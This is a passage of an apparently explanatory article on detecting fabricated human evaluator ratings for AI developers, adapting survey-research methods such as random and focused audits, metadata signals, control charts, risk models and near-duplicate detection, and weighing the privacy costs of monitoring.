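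A much simpler version shows how such a calculation works. Suppose it costs $5 to start checking an evaluator, because the checker has to learn her project's guidelines, and $1 to check each rating. The developer gets the most catches per dollar by choosing the *m* that maximises:

[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ] / (5 + *m*)

If the cheats fake everything, it is best to check one rating per person. The best number rises to three if they fake half their work, eight if they fake a tenth, and 21 if they fake 2 percent. Without the $5 starting cost, one rating per person would be best in every case, because each further check on the same person adds less than the one before. So a developer whose checkers already know the project should spread its checks over many people, at least if a single fabricated rating is enough to act on.

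Li and colleagues object that nobody knows the parameters of Biemer and Stokes's model in advance, and that prior information about them is hard to get. The simple version shows roughly how much this matters. A developer that expects cheats to fake a tenth of their work will check eight ratings per person. If the cheats actually fake 2 percent, the developer will catch about 86 percent as many of them as it could have with the same money. If they fake everything, it will catch fewer than half as many as it could have. The objection is serious, but it doesn't make the model useless. A developer with no idea what to expect could begin by checking one or two ratings from everybody and use the results to plan the next round.

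Stokes later studied fabrication in the survey that the Census Bureau used to measure errors in its 1990 census. According to Mulry and Mule (2022), in *Advances in the Use of Capture-Recapture Methodology*, this research found that interviewers were most likely to fabricate interviews with people who lived alone, because they were the hardest to find at home. After several failed visits, a frustrated interviewer would copy the name from the mailbox and make up the rest. The evaluation recommended checking one-person households at a higher rate than others. A developer could likewise check very long answers at a higher rate if early checks show that evaluators fake those more often.

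### Estimating how much is fabricated

Auditors can estimate how much of all the work is fabricated from a random audit, which checks work drawn by chance. They can't estimate this from a focused audit, which checks work that already looks suspicious, because the share of fakes in the rest of the work may differ greatly.

If a developer draws 300 ratings at random from 10,000 and finds six fabricated ones, its best estimate is 2 percent, or 200 ratings. The usual "plus or minus" margin of error works badly for rare events and can even extend below zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable. With *r* for the share found in the sample and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

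[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For six fakes in 300, this gives a range of 0.9 to 4.3 percent, so the 10,000 ratings could contain about 90 to 430 fakes.

An audit that finds no fakes only puts an upper limit on how much of the work is fabricated. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the base rate *b* at which *n* checks would find no fakes 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *b*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *b* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. The limit is about 10 percent after 30 clean checks and about 1 percent after 300. If the checker recognises only 80 percent of fakes, the limit after 300 clean checks rises to about 1.25 percent.

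How low the limit needs to be depends on what the data are for. Mulry and Mule note that even a little fabrication mattered in 1990 because the Bureau was trying to measure a small error, about 1.6 percent of the population. Similarly, a 1 percent fabrication rate hardly matters to a developer whose new model wins 70 percent of comparisons with the old one, but it could matter a great deal if the new model wins 50.5 percent.

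These calculations treat the checks as independent, which they aren't if the developer takes several from each person and fabrication is concentrated in some people's work. If the developer takes *m* ratings from each evaluator, and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same evaluator, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Ten ratings from each of 20 evaluators give as much information as 200 independent checks if ρ is 0, about 105 if it is 0.1, and only 20 if it is 1. If cheats fake everything, a clean audit of 300 ratings, 30 from each of ten evaluators, shows only that those ten people are honest, and as many as a quarter of the whole workforce could still be cheating.

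Evaluators also do different amounts of work. If a checker takes ten ratings from someone who did 1,000 and ten from someone who did 50, each checked rating represents 100 ratings for the first person but five for the second. The checker has to weight them accordingly, or the estimate will overrepresent people who did few ratings.

When checks make mistakes in both directions, the share of work they flag isn't the share that is fabricated. With detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, a check flags a share *q* = *db* + *f*(1 − *b*) of all work. Rearranging gives the base rate:

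*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If *d* is 80 percent, *f* is 5 percent and a random audit flags 6.5 percent of the ratings, the estimated base rate is 2 percent. But most of those flags are false alarms, so the estimate is much less precise than one from perfect checks. With 400 ratings in the audit, the 95 percent range runs from zero to about 5 percent. With 10,000, it narrows to between 1.4 and 2.6 percent. Both ranges assume the developer knows *d* and *f* exactly.

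Unresolved cases can affect an estimated falsification rate more than sampling error does. In the Current Population Survey, confirmed cases imply a rate of 0.09 percent. Including cases still under suspicion after a full investigation raises it to 0.24 percent, well outside the margin of error for a sample that large.

### Whether checking discourages fabrication

An audit that catches few people may still be worthwhile if it deters others from faking work. Suppose an evaluator has 100 items to rate and saves $8 worth of her time on each one she fakes. The developer checks five items at random, recognises any fakes among them, and closes her account if it finds one, which costs her $200. If she fakes ten items, she gains $80 but has a 41 percent chance of losing $200, so on average she ends up about $2 worse off. If she fakes all 100, she gains $800 and is certain to lose $200, so she ends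 up $600 better off.

So a penalty that just about deters small-scale faking can make wholesale faking very profitable. Her gain grows with every item she fakes, while her chance of getting caught can't go above 100 percent. In general, if faking one item saves her *g*, she fakes *k* of *N* items, and getting caught costs her *L*, her expected gain is:

*kg* − *L*[1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ]

For any number of checks, this is highest either when she fakes nothing or when she fakes everything. To deter her, *L* has to be at least *Ng*, here $800, and extra checks won't make up for a smaller penalty. Withholding payment for the whole batch might be enough. But if there is only a one in five chance that the developer will check her work at all, the penalty has to be five times as large, or $4,000. A loss that large is plausible only if she expects to earn a lot from the account in future. Someone who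 rents accounts and can easily get another, like the man who complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his, has much less to lose.

Real people are less calculating than this, and few of them know how many items the developer checks. The risk they perceive probably matters more than the actual risk. That is why DeMatteis and colleagues advise keeping the timing of checks secret, and why Innovations for Poverty Action also keeps surveyors from knowing which respondents or questions it will check. False accusations weaken deterrence, because the threat of punishment works only to the extent that cheating makes punishment more likely. If evaluators lose their accounts after a single flag and 5 percent of honest ratings get flagged, checking five ratings from each evaluator would remove 23 percent of the honest ones.

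DeMatteis and colleagues found that reinterviews, recordings, location tracking and other ways of monitoring interviewers have had little empirical testing as deterrents, and they could not say which preventive measures work best or worst. They cite one study in which recording interviews improved data quality and lengthened the interviews, but the improvement could have come from honest interviewers taking more care rather than from less fabrication.

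AI developers are well placed to run the missing experiment, since they can randomly assign thousands of evaluators to different announced rates of checking and then audit both groups in the same way. It would still be expensive, because an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in fabrication from 2 percent to 1 percent would require about 2,300 conclusive checks in each group, and more if the fakes came from only a few people.

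## Using metadata to choose what to check

Random checks find few fabrications when fabrication is rare. In the Current Population Survey, random reinterviews led to 41 confirmed falsifications (43 in the text of the paper by Li and colleagues), or about one for every 1,100 reinterviews. An organisation can catch more for the same money by focusing its audits on suspicious work.

Much of the suspicion that someone fabricated results comes from metadata, which are data about how they did the work, such as when they started, how long they took, where they were and what they typed. Survey researchers call much of this paradata. Audits focused on suspicious work seem to find falsifiers more effectively than random ones, and Bredl and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their review of the research.

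### What the logs can show

Most of the signals in the table below come from DeMatteis and colleagues. An honest interviewer can produce any of them, and the right-hand column lists ways this might happen.

| Signal | How faking could produce it | How honest work could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Very short interviews | The interviewer fills in the answers alone | The household is small and most questions don't apply |
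| Interviews at odd hours | The interviewer makes them up at home at night | The respondent works shifts, or the laptop's clock is wrong |
| Many cases finished just before the deadline | The interviewer invents the people she couldn't reach | People who are hard to reach finally answer the door |
| Few telephone numbers | The interviewer leaves them out so that nobody can call to check | People in the area have no telephone or won't give the number |
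| Locations far from the address | The interviewer never went there | The device had a poor satellite signal |
| A recording with clicks but no voices | Nobody else was in the room | Something was covering the microphone |
| Many refusals to be recorded | The interviewer enters a refusal to hide an invented interview | The questions are sensitive and people dislike being recorded |
| Answers keyed in with hardly a pause | The interviewer isn't waiting for anyone to speak | The interviewer is copying up notes from a real interview |

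Some signals are much stronger than others. When the Census Bureau sent workers out to list addresses for the 2010 census, it looked for places where a worker had recorded six or more separate houses within a square of about 40 feet, or within adjacent squares of that size, which is too little space for six houses. It found that 19,500 assignments contained at least one such cluster, at single houses, coffee shops and spots along a road. A worker could still have walked the street, written the addresses down and typed them in later at a coffee shop, which breaks the rules but might produce a correct list.

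Audio recordings come closest to proof. A reviewer may hear the same person answering as different respondents in several interviews, or hear a respondent say "yes" where the interviewer entered "no" to avoid follow-up questions. Each type of evidence has gaps, so the research organisation RTI combines recordings and locations with reviews of timing, missing answers, duplicate records and refusals to be recorded (Thissen and Myers, 2016).

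It is also hard to predict in which direction a falsifier's metadata will deviate. One study found that falsifying interviewers reported more eligible households and more completed interviews than their colleagues, even though coding homes as ineligible is the quickest way to get rid of a case. Some research links falsification to short interviews, while other studies found falsifiers whose interviews were remarkably long or short. These findings probably conflict because people fake whatever their job rewards. Interviewers on a monthly salary gain most by getting rid of cases, while those paid per interview gain most by inventing interviews.

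### Finding unusual interviewers

Hood and Bushery (1997) designed one of the first focused audits for the National Health Interview Survey, a large US survey of people's health. DeMatteis and colleagues summarise how it worked. Hood and Bushery assumed that cheats would keep things simple, so they measured how often each interviewer:

- coded a home as ineligible,
- recorded a household as non-minority, which let the interviewer screen it out of a longer interview,
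- completed a short interview, or
- failed to record a telephone number.

These rates vary a lot from place to place for innocent reasons, so Hood and Bushery used the 1990 census to estimate the expected rate in each interviewer's area and subtracted it from the actual rate. They standardised the four differences to put them on a common scale, then added them together. Interviewers who scored above 1.5 went into the focused audit.

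The audit found three falsifiers among 83 interviewers, a rate of 3.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for random reinterviews. With only three cases, the Wilson interval on the rate for focused reinterviews is wide, from about 1.2 to 10 percent, but even its lower end is about six times the random rate.

Adding the scores can hide a warning sign, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. For example, an interviewer with an alarming number of short interviews but unusually few missing telephone numbers can have a total near zero. Looking at the separate scores as well as the total can reveal such cases.

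Krejsa, Davis and Hill (1999) tested a similar approach in the rehearsal for the 2000 census. They looked for interviewers with unusual figures for measures such as the share of homes coded as vacant and the share of cases finished at the end of the interview period. Focused reinterviews identified ten falsifying interviewers from 1,737 cases, while random reinterviews identified one from 1,706. If the two methods were equally effective, a difference this large in favour of focused reinterviews would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

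### Control charts

Another way to decide what counts as unusual is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s. Sirkis (2012), in *Comparing Estimates and Item Nonresponse Rates of Interviewers*, applies it to the National Health Interview Survey. The chart plots one measure over time, such as the share of each month's interviews in which the family's income is missing. A central line marks the average, and control limits above and below it mark how far the figure would normally stray. The limits usually lie three standard deviations, or "three sigma", from the average. For a share that averages *p̄*, in a month with *n* interviews, they are:

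*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

In one of Sirkis's charts, income is missing from 22 percent of interviews on average. In a month with 194 interviews, anything from 13 to 31 percent counts as normal. In a month with 17 interviews, the upper limit is 52 percent and the lower limit is below zero, so the month would look normal even if no answers were missing. The lower limit matters because an interviewer with hardly any missing answers may be inventing answers.

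Sirkis distinguishes common causes, the random variation in any process, from special causes, which push a point outside the control limits or create a pattern. A special cause needs investigating, but it may be a holiday or a change of season.

Three-sigma limits are a compromise between missing real problems and investigating false alarms. If a measure follows a normal distribution, about 0.27 percent of ordinary points fall outside the limits. A developer who tracks five measures a month for 1,000 evaluators will plot 60,000 points a year and get about 160 false alarms. With two-sigma limits, it would get about 2,700.

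A more serious weakness of charts that compare an evaluator with her own past is that they miss someone who has faked a third of her work since her first day, because her record is steady. To catch her, the developer has to compare her with other people doing the same work. Sirkis does this with a second kind of chart, which compares an interviewer's monthly figure with that of the whole regional office.

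### Predicting which cases are false

Hood and Bushery picked out suspicious interviewers, while Li and colleagues tried to pick out suspicious cases, whoever the interviewer was. Li's team applied logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the Current Population Survey's random reinterviews.

They had only 41 confirmed falsifications to learn from, so they also counted cases that were still under suspicion after a full investigation. For some inconclusive cases, they assigned an outcome based on whether the same interviewer had been in trouble elsewhere. This gave them 126 "falsified" cases out of 44,746, though some of the 126 may have been honest.

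The model starts from a baseline and adds a number for each feature of the case. With *p* as the probability of falsification:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = −3.89 + the sum of the numbers that apply

| Feature of the case | Number added |
|---|---|
| No interview, for example because the home was ineligible or the person refused | 0 |
| Short interview in person | +0.48 |
| Short interview by telephone | −0.03 |
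| Longer interview in person | −0.89 |
| Longer interview by telephone | −1.74 |
| Interviewer with at least five years' experience on the survey | −0.52 |
| Interview completed within the survey's scheduled week | −0.86 |

"Short" meant under ten minutes in a household's first or fifth month in the survey, and under four and a half minutes in other months. The model also adds a number between −0.23 and −1.59 for each month except the eighth, which is the last.

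Suppose an inexperienced interviewer reports a short visit in a household's last month, outside the scheduled week. Only the +0.48 applies, and the predicted probability of falsification is 3.2 percent. That is about 35 times the 0.09 percent predicted for a longer telephone interview in the same month by an experienced interviewer who finished on time. But 3.2 percent is the highest probability the model can give, so about 97 in 100 of the interviews it rates most suspicious are genuine. The model can help decide what to check, but its predictions are far too weak to justify punishing anyone.

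When the model compares a falsified case with an honest one, it rates the falsified case as riskier 63 percent of the time, less risky 18 percent of the time, and equally risky 19 percent of the time.

### Three ways to use the predictions

Li and colleagues compared three designs with the Bureau's existing one, keeping the number of reinterviews the same:

- **Proportional:** every case can be selected, with a chance proportional to its predicted probability of falsification.
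- **Truncated:** the Bureau takes a random sample from the riskiest fifth of cases and ignores the rest.
- **Stratified:** the Bureau takes 75 percent of its sample from the riskiest fifth and 25 percent from everything else.

They tested these designs in two ways. First, they split the data into two 15-month cycles, fitted the model to one and used it to select cases from the other. However, they knew whether a case was falsified only if the Bureau had already reinterviewed it. So they also ran a simulation in which they labeled each of the 1.7 million original cases falsified or honest, then fitted models to random samples of them. The table shows how many falsified cases each design would find for every one the existing design finds.

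| Design | Real data | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.46 to 1.74 | 1.43 to 1.71 |
| Truncated | 1.72 to 2.08 | 1.80 to 2.25 |
| Stratified | 1.43 to 1.74 | 1.56 to 1.86 |

DeMatteis and colleagues summarise the gains as roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times the existing yield. This is a little generous, because the 2.3 comes from a version of the simulation in which the sampler knew every case's true probability of falsification, which nobody knows in practice. The lower figures in the simulation come from a model that lacked an important predictor, which is a more realistic situation.

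The simulation also assumes that falsification follows the kind of pattern the model is designed to detect, so the results on real data are better evidence. But the model wasn't very stable on real data. Short visits and the interviewer's experience were statistically significant only in the second cycle, and finishing on time only in the first, even though the Bureau had made no major change to the survey in between. All three designs still beat the existing one in both cycles.

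The gains are modest in absolute terms. In a simulated month with 221 falsified cases among about 60,000, the existing design would find six or seven of them with 1,800 reinterviews. The truncated design would find about 15 with a good model, and the stratified design about 12.

Li and colleagues prefer the stratified design even though it finds fewer falsified cases than the truncated one. The truncated design never checks the safer-looking four-fifths of cases, so the Bureau can't tell how much falsification they contain or whether the model still works. The proportional design checks some of them, but so rarely that one checked case may represent 400 times as many cases as another, which makes any estimate of total falsification very unstable. In the stratified design, that ratio is at most 12.

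### Why some checks must stay random

The strongest evidence for keeping a random share comes from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over. *Preventing interview falsifications during fieldwork* (Bergmann, Schuller and Malter, 2019) describes what happened after an agency in one country found that a group of its interviewers had invented interviews. The agency declared 686 interviews by 18 people fabricated, which gave the researchers far more examples than usual.

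One study used cluster analysis, which groups similar records, to divide interviews into two groups. The analysis used 19 measures, including the interview's length, the interviewer's pace, the number of attempts to contact the household and whether the interviewer had left any notes. The suspicious group contained 91 percent of the fabricated interviews and 5 percent of the valid ones.

SHARE then used the method during its next round of interviews, in 2017. About every four weeks, the researchers flagged interviewers if most of their interviews looked extremely suspicious, and asked the local agencies to contact at least three of each flagged interviewer's respondents. The agencies also continued their random checks.

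| Type of check | Interviews checked | Fabricated interviews found | Share fabricated | Interviewers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 1,226 | 52 | 4.2% | 2 |
| Random | 28,719 | 67 | 0.2% | 4 |

The focused checks were about 18 times as productive as the random ones, partly because an agency that found a problem then checked all of that interviewer's work. But they missed four of the six interviewers who fabricated interviews, and more than half of the fabricated interviews. If SHARE had dropped its random checks once it had a method with a 91 percent detection rate, it would have missed those four people and would not have known that its method was failing.

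One reason for the drop is that the 91 percent came from one country and one group of cheats. Bergmann and colleagues also set a very strict threshold, and the interviews they missed scored just below it, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes but required more checks. The first focused checks confirmed nobody. Checkers couldn't reach some respondents, and others, particularly the very old, couldn't remember whether anyone had interviewed them.

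People can also change their behaviour when they learn what the organisation is looking for. *Algorithmic Approaches to Detecting Interviewer Fabrication in Surveys*, a dissertation by Birnbaum (2012), describes software that records how interviewers use an electronic form and learns to recognise fabrication from labelled examples. A later paper, *Using behavioral data to identify interviewer fabrication in surveys* (2013), reports that the software classified interviews with up to 96 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 86 percent when interviewers knew about the software, had some idea how it worked and were paid to avoid detection.

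Accuracy of 86 percent is impressive, but the error rate more than tripled, from 4 to 14 percent, which would make the software's flags much less reliable in a real audit. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 ratings are fabricated and the software is equally accurate on fabricated and honest work. About a third of the ratings it flags are fabricated at 96 percent accuracy, compared with only about one in nine at 86 percent.

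A developer that checks only the results its model flags will find the kinds of fabrication it already knows about. As it adds these to the training data, it will become more confident in a model that was not trained on the others, and the problem will get worse over time. Random checks are the main way to discover new methods of fabrication.

### Metadata on an evaluation platform

AI developers can do much of this more easily than survey organisations. For the Census Bureau, one of the main obstacles to the designs that Li and colleagues tested was getting data from each interview back in time to choose the reinterviews. An evaluation platform already has the data on its server. It can also assign items to evaluators at random, which removes a problem that DeMatteis and colleagues raise: interviewers may get different results because they work in different places. If two evaluators with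 randomly assigned items have very different records, the items are unlikely to be the reason.

**Time per item** is useful only in relation to the length of the text. Suppose ratings on a project usually take 30 seconds plus a quarter of a second per word. Two answers totaling 1,200 words should then take about five and a half minutes. Someone who submits a rating after 40 seconds would have had to read 1,800 words a minute. But she may have seen at once that one answer was in the wrong language and not needed to read the rest. Comparing her time with other people's times on the same item is better, because they would have noticed this too. A long time is even less informative, since she may have left the page open while doing something else.

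An evaluator who pastes text may be reusing an old comment or taking one from an AI model. She may also be writing in a word processor because the platform once lost her work, or quoting the answer she is criticising. The platform can separate some of these cases by checking whether the text appears in the item or in her earlier comments.

**Changes of device or location** may mean that someone has sold or rented out their account, but people also buy laptops, travel and use VPNs for privacy. A new device or location that coincides with a sudden change in speed, typing rhythm or working hours is more suspicious than either change alone.

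**Two accounts on one device or internet connection** may belong to one person, or to a couple, flatmates or customers of the same internet café. The developer can check whether the accounts are ever active at the same time and whether they rate the same items. It should at least avoid using one account to review the other's work.

Bergmann and colleagues waited until a country had at least ten active interviewers and 500 interviews before running their analysis, and they compared interviews only with others of the same type from the same country. A developer should similarly compare evaluators only with others working on the same project and type of task. Otherwise, the comparison will mostly reflect differences between tasks, such as the extra time it takes to rate long answers.

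### An example with 100 checks

Suppose five evaluators have each rated 400 items, and the developer can check only 100 of the 2,000 ratings. For each evaluator, it measures the share of items that took less than a third of the expected time, the share of comments pasted in, and the share of work submitted in the last two hours before a deadline. Following Hood and Bushery, it subtracts the project's usual rate from the evaluator's rate on each measure, divides by the standard deviation across all the project's evaluators, and adds the three results.

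The developer makes 40 random checks, eight on each evaluator. It divides the other 60 among the evaluators who score above 1.5, in proportion to their scores.

| Evaluator | Very fast | Pasted | Near the deadline | Score | Random checks | Focused checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Usual rate (standard deviation)* | 6% (4) | 10% (8) | 15% (10) | | | |
| A | 4% | 6% | 10% | −1.5 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 8% | 10% | 35% | 2.5 | 8 | 18 |
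| C | 18% | 14% | 20% | 4.0 | 8 | 28 |
| D | 6% | 34% | 5% | 2.0 | 8 | 14 |
| E | 2% | 2% | 15% | −2.0 | 8 | 0 |

The checkers find nothing wrong with B, who has another job and works in the evenings before deadlines, or with D, who writes her comments in a word processor. They find nine fabricated ratings among the 36 they check from C, and one among the eight from E, whose metadata looked the cleanest.

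Ten of the 100 checked ratings are fabricated, but 10 percent is not a good estimate for all 2,000, because the developer deliberately checked more of the suspicious people's work. It can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each fabricated rating as standing for all the ratings that had to go unchecked for it to be picked. If π*ᵢ* is the chance that rating *i* had of being selected, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the rating turned out to be fabricated and 0 if it didn't, the estimated number of fabricated ratings is the sum over all the checked ratings:

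*F* = Σ *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ*

The developer checked 36 of C's 400 ratings, so each checked rating represents about 11, and the nine fabricated ones represent 100. It checked only eight of E's ratings, so the one fabricated rating it found there represents 50. The estimate is therefore 150 fabricated ratings, or 7.5 percent of the total. The focused checks alone found seven fabricated ratings among 60, which would have suggested a rate of nearly 12 percent, and they would not have included any of E's ratings.

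A third of the estimate now rests on one rating, so it is imprecise. If E faked 20 of her 400 ratings, eight checks had about a one in three chance of finding any. The estimate for her would be at least 50 if they found one and zero if they didn't. More random checks would make the estimate less variable but would leave fewer checks for C.

The formula works only if every rating had some chance of selection and the developer knows that chance. A purely focused audit gives A's and E's ratings no chance, and weighting can't correct for that. The developer also has to record the chances when it draws the sample. If a manager adds a few of C's ratings because they look odd, the developer can use them as evidence against C but has to leave them out of the estimate.

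There is no ideal split between random and focused checks. Li and colleagues took a quarter of their stratified sample from the cases that looked safest, while SHARE had agencies verify at least a fifth of every interviewer's completed interviews. A new project with no confirmed cases of fabrication should probably begin with mostly random checks and move towards focused ones as it learns which signals predict fabrication.

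### What monitoring costs honest workers

Metadata cost little to collect, but using them to catch cheats also burdens some honest evaluators, most obviously the fastest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 evaluators are faking their work, and that a speed rule flags 80 percent of them and 3 percent of everyone else. It will flag 16 cheats and about 29 honest people, many of whom may be fast because they are experienced. The honest people may never notice if the developer only checks more of their work, but they will lose income if the platform automatically suspends flagged accounts.

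Time limits make speed a worse signal. When workers lose their pay for tasks that run over, as on the project bianet described, honest workers have to hurry too, and their records look more like those of people who don't read the answers. A speed rule can also teach cheats to leave the page open for a plausible five minutes before clicking, which makes the timing data less useful without improving the ratings.

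Little is known about how monitoring affects people who do AI data work. In its statement to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier did not say how many of the accounts it deactivates belong to honest people. An honest worker who gets no explanation can't offer an innocent reason for what was flagged, such as a new laptop or a sister who works on the same platform. The fear of retaliation that 科技迷M found among contractors may also make people reluctant to contest a decision even when they could.

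Survey interviewers seem to have accepted some monitoring. DeMatteis and colleagues report that in an early trial of audio recording, about 87 percent of interviewers were positive or neutral about using it to detect falsification. They gave their opinions to the people running the trial, though, which may have made them more polite. Respondents had to consent to being recorded and could stop the recording at any time.

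Monitoring is a greater privacy risk for remote evaluators, because many work at home on their own computers. Software that records the whole screen or every keystroke can capture private messages and passwords, and location tracking can reveal where they live. If evaluators work on real users' prompts, as OpenAI's contractors do, recording their screens also puts those users' privacy at risk by creating another copy of what they typed.

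A developer can avoid most of this by collecting data only inside the task page. To find unusually fast work, it needs to know when an item was opened and when the rating arrived, without using a camera or listing other open programs. It could record that someone pasted 200 characters without logging every keystroke. More intrusive monitoring might catch a few more cheats, but even close supervision doesn't prevent all fabrication. Birnbaum cites a survey of interviewers in a supervised telephone call centre, where 6 percent admitted to inventing entire interviews and 13 percent to inventing at least part of one.

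## Finding copied and nearly copied records

Spagat points out that a copied interview looks real when read alone. Robbins (2018), in *New Frontiers in Detecting Data Fabrication*, adds that it preserves the usual relationships between answers to different questions. The copier can also choose which interviews to copy, so an interviewer who can't find enough young men can duplicate her interviews with the ones she has found.

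*Don't Get Duped* (Kuriakose and Robbins, 2015), the paper Spagat's comment discusses, points out that copying also gets past some standard tests for fabricated data. One test looks for straight-lining, which is giving the same answer to a long run of questions. Another uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of real-world numbers. Copies of real answers will usually pass both tests if the originals do.

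A reinterviewer may still catch the copier by contacting the supposed respondent. Otherwise, someone has to compare the records with each other.

### Exact copies

The simplest method is to search for records that agree on every answer. Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, searched 1,721 national surveys with 2.3 million respondents. Across 162 of those surveys, they found 5,893 records that were identical to another record in the same survey.

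To work out how often this would happen by chance, they adapted the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday. In a survey with *N* respondents and *k* independent yes/no questions, the chance of at least one identical pair is approximately:

1 − exp(−*N*²/2ᵏ⁺¹)

For 1,330 respondents, the average sample size, the chance is about 1 in 1,200 with 30 independent questions and less than 1 in a trillion with 60. Real questions are not independent, but the surveys averaged 228 questions, and many had more than two possible answers.

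Chance is therefore a poor explanation for most of the duplicates, but fabrication isn't the only alternative. About half of the affected surveys had a single duplicate, which could mean that a clerk entered one form twice. Clerical error is a much less plausible explanation for a survey from Ecuador in 2000, where 733 of 1,200 records were identical to at least one other. Slomczynski and colleagues also note that a researcher can't tell which of two identical records is the original, so deleting one may remove the real interview.

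A copier can defeat a search for exact duplicates by changing one answer. Blasius and Sausen, in *Detecting Fabricated Interviews Using the Hamming Distance*, describe what seems to be an example from PISA 2009, an international study of school students. School principals filled in a questionnaire themselves, so no interviewer could have copied it, and Blasius and Sausen attribute the copying to staff with access to the data file.

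An earlier study of the same data had found 91 pairs of records with identical answers to 184 questions, mostly in Slovenia, Italy and the United Arab Emirates. When the researchers compared only 40 questions, they found 146 pairs. Comparing fewer questions makes chance matches more likely in every country, but most of the increase came from the same three, which suggests that someone copied records and then altered a few answers. One pair of Slovenian records, compared across 34 answers, differed only in the order of two neighbouring values.

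### The maximum percentage match

Kuriakose and Robbins wrote a program to find altered copies. It compares each record with every other record in the survey and keeps the highest share of answers on which they agree. For record *i*, with *Q* questions, this maximum percentage match is:

*Mᵢ* = 100 × max (number of questions on which *i* and *j* agree) / *Q*, over all other records *j*

In a survey of three people, if one record agrees with the second on 75 percent of questions and with the third on 25 percent, its maximum percentage match is 75. To find this figure for every record in a survey of 1,000 people, the program has to compare 499,500 pairs.

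To find out how high the maximum match should go in data without fabrication, Kuriakose and Robbins simulated 100,000 surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes/no questions. The average maximum match was 66 percent, and none exceeded 85 percent. When they let answers to different questions correlate, the average rose but the maximum stayed below 85 percent. They then checked two long-running American surveys that researchers trust, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Only 35 respondents, fewer than 0.05 percent, matched someone else on more than 85 percent of questions.

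They concluded that a match above 85 percent was suspicious, and that a survey probably contained fabricated data if more than 5 percent of its respondents had such a match. They applied this rule to 1,008 national surveys from 154 countries and territories, all with at least 75 questions. About 36 percent of the surveys had no near-duplicates, 47 percent had them in fewer than 5 percent of observations, and 17 percent had them in at least 5 percent. According to Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys?* (2016), the share of surveys in this last group was 5 percent in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 26 percent elsewhere.

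### Why honest people can match

Pew Research Center, which runs surveys in many countries, disputed the finding. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, argue that the number of matches depends on four ordinary features of a survey:

- **Number of questions:** two people are more likely to agree on almost all of 20 questions than on almost all of 100.
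- **Number of possible answers:** people agree more often when they choose between two answers than between seven.
- **Sample size:** each respondent in a larger survey has more people to match.
- **How alike respondents are:** people who share opinions give similar answers.

The simulation by Kuriakose and Robbins seems to have assumed that half of respondents would say yes to each question, which gives two people a 50 percent chance of agreeing on it. But if 85 percent of people give the same answer to a question, two people will agree on it about 75 percent of the time. The table shows the effect of this difference for 100 independent questions and 1,000 respondents.

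| Chance of agreeing on each question | Chance that a pair agrees on 85 or more | Average number of such matches per respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4 trillion | Practically 0 |
| 60% | 1 in 20 million | 0.00005 |
| 70% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1 in 90 | 11 |
| 80% | 1 in 8 | 128 |

At 50 percent, a pair reaches 85 matches with a probability of about 2 in 10 trillion, so even 100,000 simulated surveys, with 50 billion pairs in total, would be unlikely to contain one such pair. At 75 percent, each respondent reaches 85 matches with about 11 others on average. These pairs are concentrated among people with the most typical answers, so fewer respondents belong to one than if the pairs were spread evenly. If every question splits 85 to 15, roughly two-thirds of an entirely honest sample would match at least one other respondent this closely.

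Simmons and colleagues repeated the original simulation but let the share of people saying yes vary at random between questions. In a typical simulated survey of 1,000 people, 91 percent of respondents had a near-duplicate with 20 questions, and 15 percent did with 60. With 120 questions, more than a third of the surveys still contained near-duplicates.

They also drew random sets of questions and respondents from real surveys. When they used 80 questions from the 2012 American National Election Study, each with two to four possible answers, 25 percent of respondents in a typical sample of 1,000 had near-duplicates. Samples from a survey in Lebanon had more near-duplicates than comparable American samples, even with 100 or 120 questions. The full versions of both surveys had passed the 85 percent test.

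Near-duplicates also appeared in Pew's own American telephone surveys, although supervisors could listen to the interviews live and Pew had little reason to suspect fabrication. In four political surveys, between 12 and 39 percent of respondents were near-duplicates. In a survey about religion, the figure was at most 7 percent in random samples of about 1,000 people, but when the researchers analysed religious groups separately, it was 39 percent for Mormons, 33 percent for atheists, 31 percent for Southern Baptists and 1 percent for Jews.

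These examples show that honest people's answers can match, but they are weaker evidence against the nearly one-in-five result than they seem. The political surveys had about 30 to 50 questions and the religious one had 41, while every survey Kuriakose and Robbins tested had at least 75. The Lebanese samples are a more serious problem for the threshold because some came from surveys with at least 75 questions.

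An appendix to Pew Research Center's *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016) reports a regression on 367 of Pew's international surveys. Surveys with larger samples had a higher percentage of near-duplicates, and those with a larger share of questions offering five or more answers had a lower percentage. Once the analysis controlled for these two features, the number of questions made no significant difference, although Pew's simulations had found a strong effect. The surveys may be too similar in length for the effect to show, but the regression by itself supports only part of Pew's argument.

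Near-duplicates turn up in small studies too. *Detecting Duplication in Students’ Research Data* (2015) examined 18 datasets that psychology students had submitted for assessment. It found no complete duplicates but many partial ones, which it attributes to the choice of questions, poor data screening or the participants.

### What survived the dispute

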